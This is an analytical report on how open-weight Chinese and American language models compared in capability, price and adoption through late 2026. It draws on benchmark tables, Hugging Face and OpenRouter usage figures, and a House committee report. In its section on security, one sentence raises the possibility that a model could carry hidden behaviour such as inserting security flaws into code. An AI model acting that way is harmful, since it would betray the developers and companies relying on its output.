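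Nvidia again mainly promoted speed, saying Super would generate tokens up to five times as fast, with what it called frontier-level accuracy. Briski said open models were essential for the United States to keep its leadership, and Nvidia used similar language in its press release. Like the signatories of the July letter, she assumed the United States was ahead.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo in December 2026

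Amazon, which had barely featured in the August coverage, released Ergo on 1 December. It was then the strongest American open model, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Two days later, Raschka compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public.

| Model | Developer's country | Access | Progress Index score | First closed model at that level | Lag on 3 December |
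| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | Open | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Twenty-nine days later, the lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed, so lags measured on different dates are not directly comparable.

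Raschka concluded that the leading Chinese and American open models were about three months apart. This estimate is based on the 84 days Anthropic took to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. Moonshot or Amazon might need more or less time to make the same improvement.

A direct comparison gives a wider range. A closed model reached Kimi K3's score in April, but none reached Ergo's until June, so Ergo scored higher than K3. The first Chinese open model at Ergo's level therefore probably came out after K3, and K3.1 Pro had certainly passed that level by 4 November. This puts Ergo between 27 and 127 days behind. America's best open model in December was better than the Chinese model that had caused alarm in July, but by then Moonshot had released the stronger K3.1 Pro.

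Amazon's launch figures allow a more detailed comparison. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon use private tasks, while the other four tests are public. Each test is scored from 0 to 100. The last column gives the highest score among Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Beam | Muse Spark Open | GLM-5.3 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
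| DeepSWE | 3.7 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 3.0 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE | 4.1 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |

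In Amazon's full set of twelve tests, K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public ones, and Ergo won all three private ones. Amazon regards the private tests as the most objective because it kept their data out of training. But it drew the tasks from its own businesses, and Ergo's developers may have trained it for similar work, which outsiders cannot check. Amazon also ran most of the tests itself, so the most cautious conclusion is that K3.1 Pro was somewhat better overall and the two were close on everyday programming.

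The comparison with August is clearer. Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on eleven of the twelve tests, while Muse Spark Open lost to it on all twelve. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small also beat Muse Spark Open on eleven tests. On 15 October, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, but within seven weeks it was no better than third.

The gap between open and closed models looks small on some of these tests and very large on others. K3.1 Pro did better than any closed model on DeepSWE, but on Ultra Long Horizon it scored 13.1 to Fable 5.2's 72.6. On AI SWE, it was only three points ahead of GPT-5.5, a closed model from the spring, which suggests a lag much longer than Raschka's 64 days. Like DeepSeek V4 in April, K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model that nearly matched the closed leaders on public tests but did much worse on private ones. Ergo was also far behind the closed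 models on the private tests, so this weakness is not limited to Chinese developers.

### Parameter counts as a measure of the gap

Parameter counts predict these rankings badly, though The Next Web based much of its case about Nvidia on them. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion and is four months older, on all twelve of Amazon's tests. Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3 on the Progress Index with about 40% as many parameters, so a trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 could overtake K3 too.

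A large model is usually better than a small one that the same developer trained in the same way. But companies train on different data, for different lengths of time and with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and methods improve from month to month. Total parameter counts also overstate how much more computation Kimi K3 needs than Ergo, since K3 has only about 1.9 times as many active parameters.

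Total parameter count is even less useful for comparing open models with closed ones, because the leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. It mainly shows how much memory a model needs, and therefore who can afford to run it.

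## Which open models developers and companies use

Developers and companies used Chinese open models more than American ones in 2026, and neither Muse Glimmer nor Lightning had visibly changed that by December. A company may prefer a weaker model because it is cheaper, easier to modify or acceptable to its security department. Use is harder to measure than capability because nobody has to report which models they run on their own computers, so every published figure misses some use.

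### Downloads from Hugging Face

Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded family of open models by September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which followed about 1,500 of the main open language models, found that Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in downloads in summer 2025 and then widened their lead. American developers had therefore been behind in downloads for about a year when Muse Glimmer and Lightning came out.

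Hugging Face published new counts on 14 August 2026, too early to show any effect of the two releases.

| Developer | Downloads in 2026, up to the August report | Derivative models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

The download figures come from The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* and Fortune (2026), and the derivative counts come from Constellation Research. Meta's derivative count is an estimate based on Hugging Face's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many.

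Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads, nearly 50% more than Hugging Face recorded. Fortune reported that these took place within six months, but CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, described the figure as a cumulative total that includes other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. Qwen comes first either way, with nine times Meta's downloads on Hugging Face alone.

A download is a request for a model's files, and Lambert and Brand note that automated requests count too. A company whose servers fetch a model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads, while one that saves a copy and serves millions of customers from it may add only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), an analysis of five years of Hugging Face's records, still treats downloads as the closest available substitute for data on adoption.

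Automated use favours small, old models. One example in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for search engines. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Qwen's downloads also came mainly from its small models. Qwen does lead in downloads, but this is poor evidence of what people choose at 30 billion parameters.

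### Derivative models

A derivative is a published model made from another model, for instance by fine-tuning or quantizing it. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads that developers chose a model deliberately. Qwen had the most derivatives by mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

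The count still includes a lot of repackaging. Nearly a fifth of the Qwen derivatives (28,531) were conversions to GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, and Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of them. The count also leaves out models that companies adapt and keep private, which may be the most valuable.

By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. That is about the total Qwen would have reached if it had kept gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, as it did in the first seven months of the year. Muse Glimmer and Lightning do not seem to have slowed Qwen's growth, though the total is too rounded to rule out a small change.

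According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organizations published between January and July were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many large models converted for its own hardware but no original model of that size. These derivatives would count as American in a tally of releases by country.

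### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter measures how much text models process, so its figures are closer to actual use. Axios reported that its five most used models by weekly tokens in mid-July were all Chinese, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. China Daily's claim about API calls is probably based on this ranking. Gordon (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter during one week in July. In October the top three models were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post.

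These figures cover a single marketplace, whose customers can switch models easily and so have good reason to look for low prices. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and anyone who runs a model privately. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to the journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

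Token counts also overstate the use of models that write at length, such as Qwen3.8 27B. A company using Qwen3.8 27B could appear to use AI three times as much as one doing the same work with Muse Glimmer.

Nor does heavy use bring in much money. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla data showing that open models had 20% of token use but 4% of revenue. If both shares cover the same market, closed models earned about six times as much per token:

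(96/80) ÷ (4/20) = 6

### Muse Glimmer and Lightning since August

Muse Glimmer's quantized files have about 137,000 monthly downloads, compared with the 32 million a month that Meta's older models averaged earlier in the year. This comparison understates Muse Glimmer's use, because someone who installs an assistant on a home computer may download it once and use it for months, and because the 137,000 figure excludes the full-precision weights and other people's conversions.

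Qwen3.8-27B, which came out four days later, is a fairer comparison. 凤凰网 reports that it received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, faster growth than any earlier model on the site, and nearly 19,000 in less than three months. Muse Glimmer and Lightning therefore attracted less attention in their first month. But likes measure enthusiasm more than use. According to The AI Wire, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

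Neither American model was in the top three of OpenRouter's October ranking. This matters more for Lightning, because Nvidia built it for high-volume agent work. Muse Glimmer could be popular on laptops without appearing in the ranking.

Hosting companies made the models available quickly. Nvidia offered Muse Glimmer on its trial service from the day Meta released it. The known uses of Lightning are weaker evidence of demand, since LangChain's test and Perplexity's planned version both had ties to Nvidia.

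### The claim about 80% of American startups

The News, a Pakistani newspaper, cites "some estimates" for the often repeated claim that about 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. The figure appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told The Economist in August 2025 that if a startup pitching to his firm used an open model, there was about an 80% chance the model was Chinese.

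Casado's estimate was an impression, not a survey result, and it covered only startups that had already chosen an open model and wanted money from one investor. Many startups use only closed models. If a quarter of all startups used open models, his estimate would mean that 20% of all startups used Chinese ones.

### The House report of November 2026

Better evidence about individual companies comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. Andrew Garbarino chairs the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and John Moolenaar the Select Committee on China. They had opened their investigation in April and obtained documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from an Indian news agency, describes what the companies told them:

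- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
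- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognized the underlying model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in Chinese companies' sales figures. It might also add little to download counts or to usage on OpenRouter.

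These three large deployments cannot show how common such use is. The chairmen chose companies that used Chinese models and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). To describe wider use, they relied partly on a finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over a year. 龙 had reported the same percentage in July and traced it to the spring report by Hugging Face (2026), so the figure appears to predate the August releases too.

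The chairmen concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". They wrote this more than three months after Muse Glimmer and Lightning came out, but eleven days before Amazon released Ergo. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open model in the ranking they used was tenth, behind six Chinese models.

The chairmen compared the situation to the spread of cheap network equipment from China's Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison, because downloaded software is usually much easier to replace than equipment on a mobile phone mast. The chairmen argued that models are harder to trace because developers can adapt and rename them, and Composer 2 is an example.

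Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations from the chairmen. They wanted a national programme to develop American open models and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post adds that they asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use those developers' products. The administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

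None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb had told Gordon in July that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all through approved American service providers. Quartz (2026) reported that after the chairmen wrote to DoorDash that month, a spokesperson told reporters the company looked forward to discussing safe and responsible use. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

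### Why companies choose Chinese models

The House committee chairmen and the companies largely agree on why companies use Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, the chairmen listed competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

Cost matters most for routine work. According to Gordon, DoorDash's chief technology officer said the company gave "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi, and the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the exchange had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. The table shows typical prices for a million output tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

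| Model | Developer's country | Price per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 |
| Muse Glimmer | United States | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.87 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | United States | about $0.20 |

Gordon collected the prices for Fable and the Chinese models in July. Muse Glimmer's price, as listed by Artificial Analysis, is nearly four times the median for comparable models. On rented servers, Muse Glimmer costs more per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, so companies have little reason to switch to it unless they run it themselves. Lightning is an American option that is cheap per token, though not always per task.

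Muse Glimmer has the same licence as mid-sized Qwen models, which removes an advantage Qwen had over Llama but gives Meta no advantage over Qwen. The terms for Chinese models could become less attractive. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and Beijing may still restrict foreign downloads. Either change would give companies a reason to look elsewhere when they next upgrade.

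Qwen is also easy to modify because it comes in many sizes and thousands of developers have already adapted it. A company can test an idea on a small version and then move to a larger one. Muse Glimmer came in only one size. Nvidia's published training data could help companies adapt Lightning, but they would be starting from a less accurate model than Qwen.

Security rules give the American models their clearest advantage. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Lambert's view that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. The chairmen accepted that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The model itself could still have hidden behaviour, such as adding security flaws to code.

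Muse Glimmer was an improvement on Google's Gemma 4 31B for companies under rules against using Chinese models, but companies free to use them had the stronger Qwen3.8-27B within days. If Washington adopted the chairmen's proposals, such rules would cover more companies, and American models could gain users even if they didn't improve.
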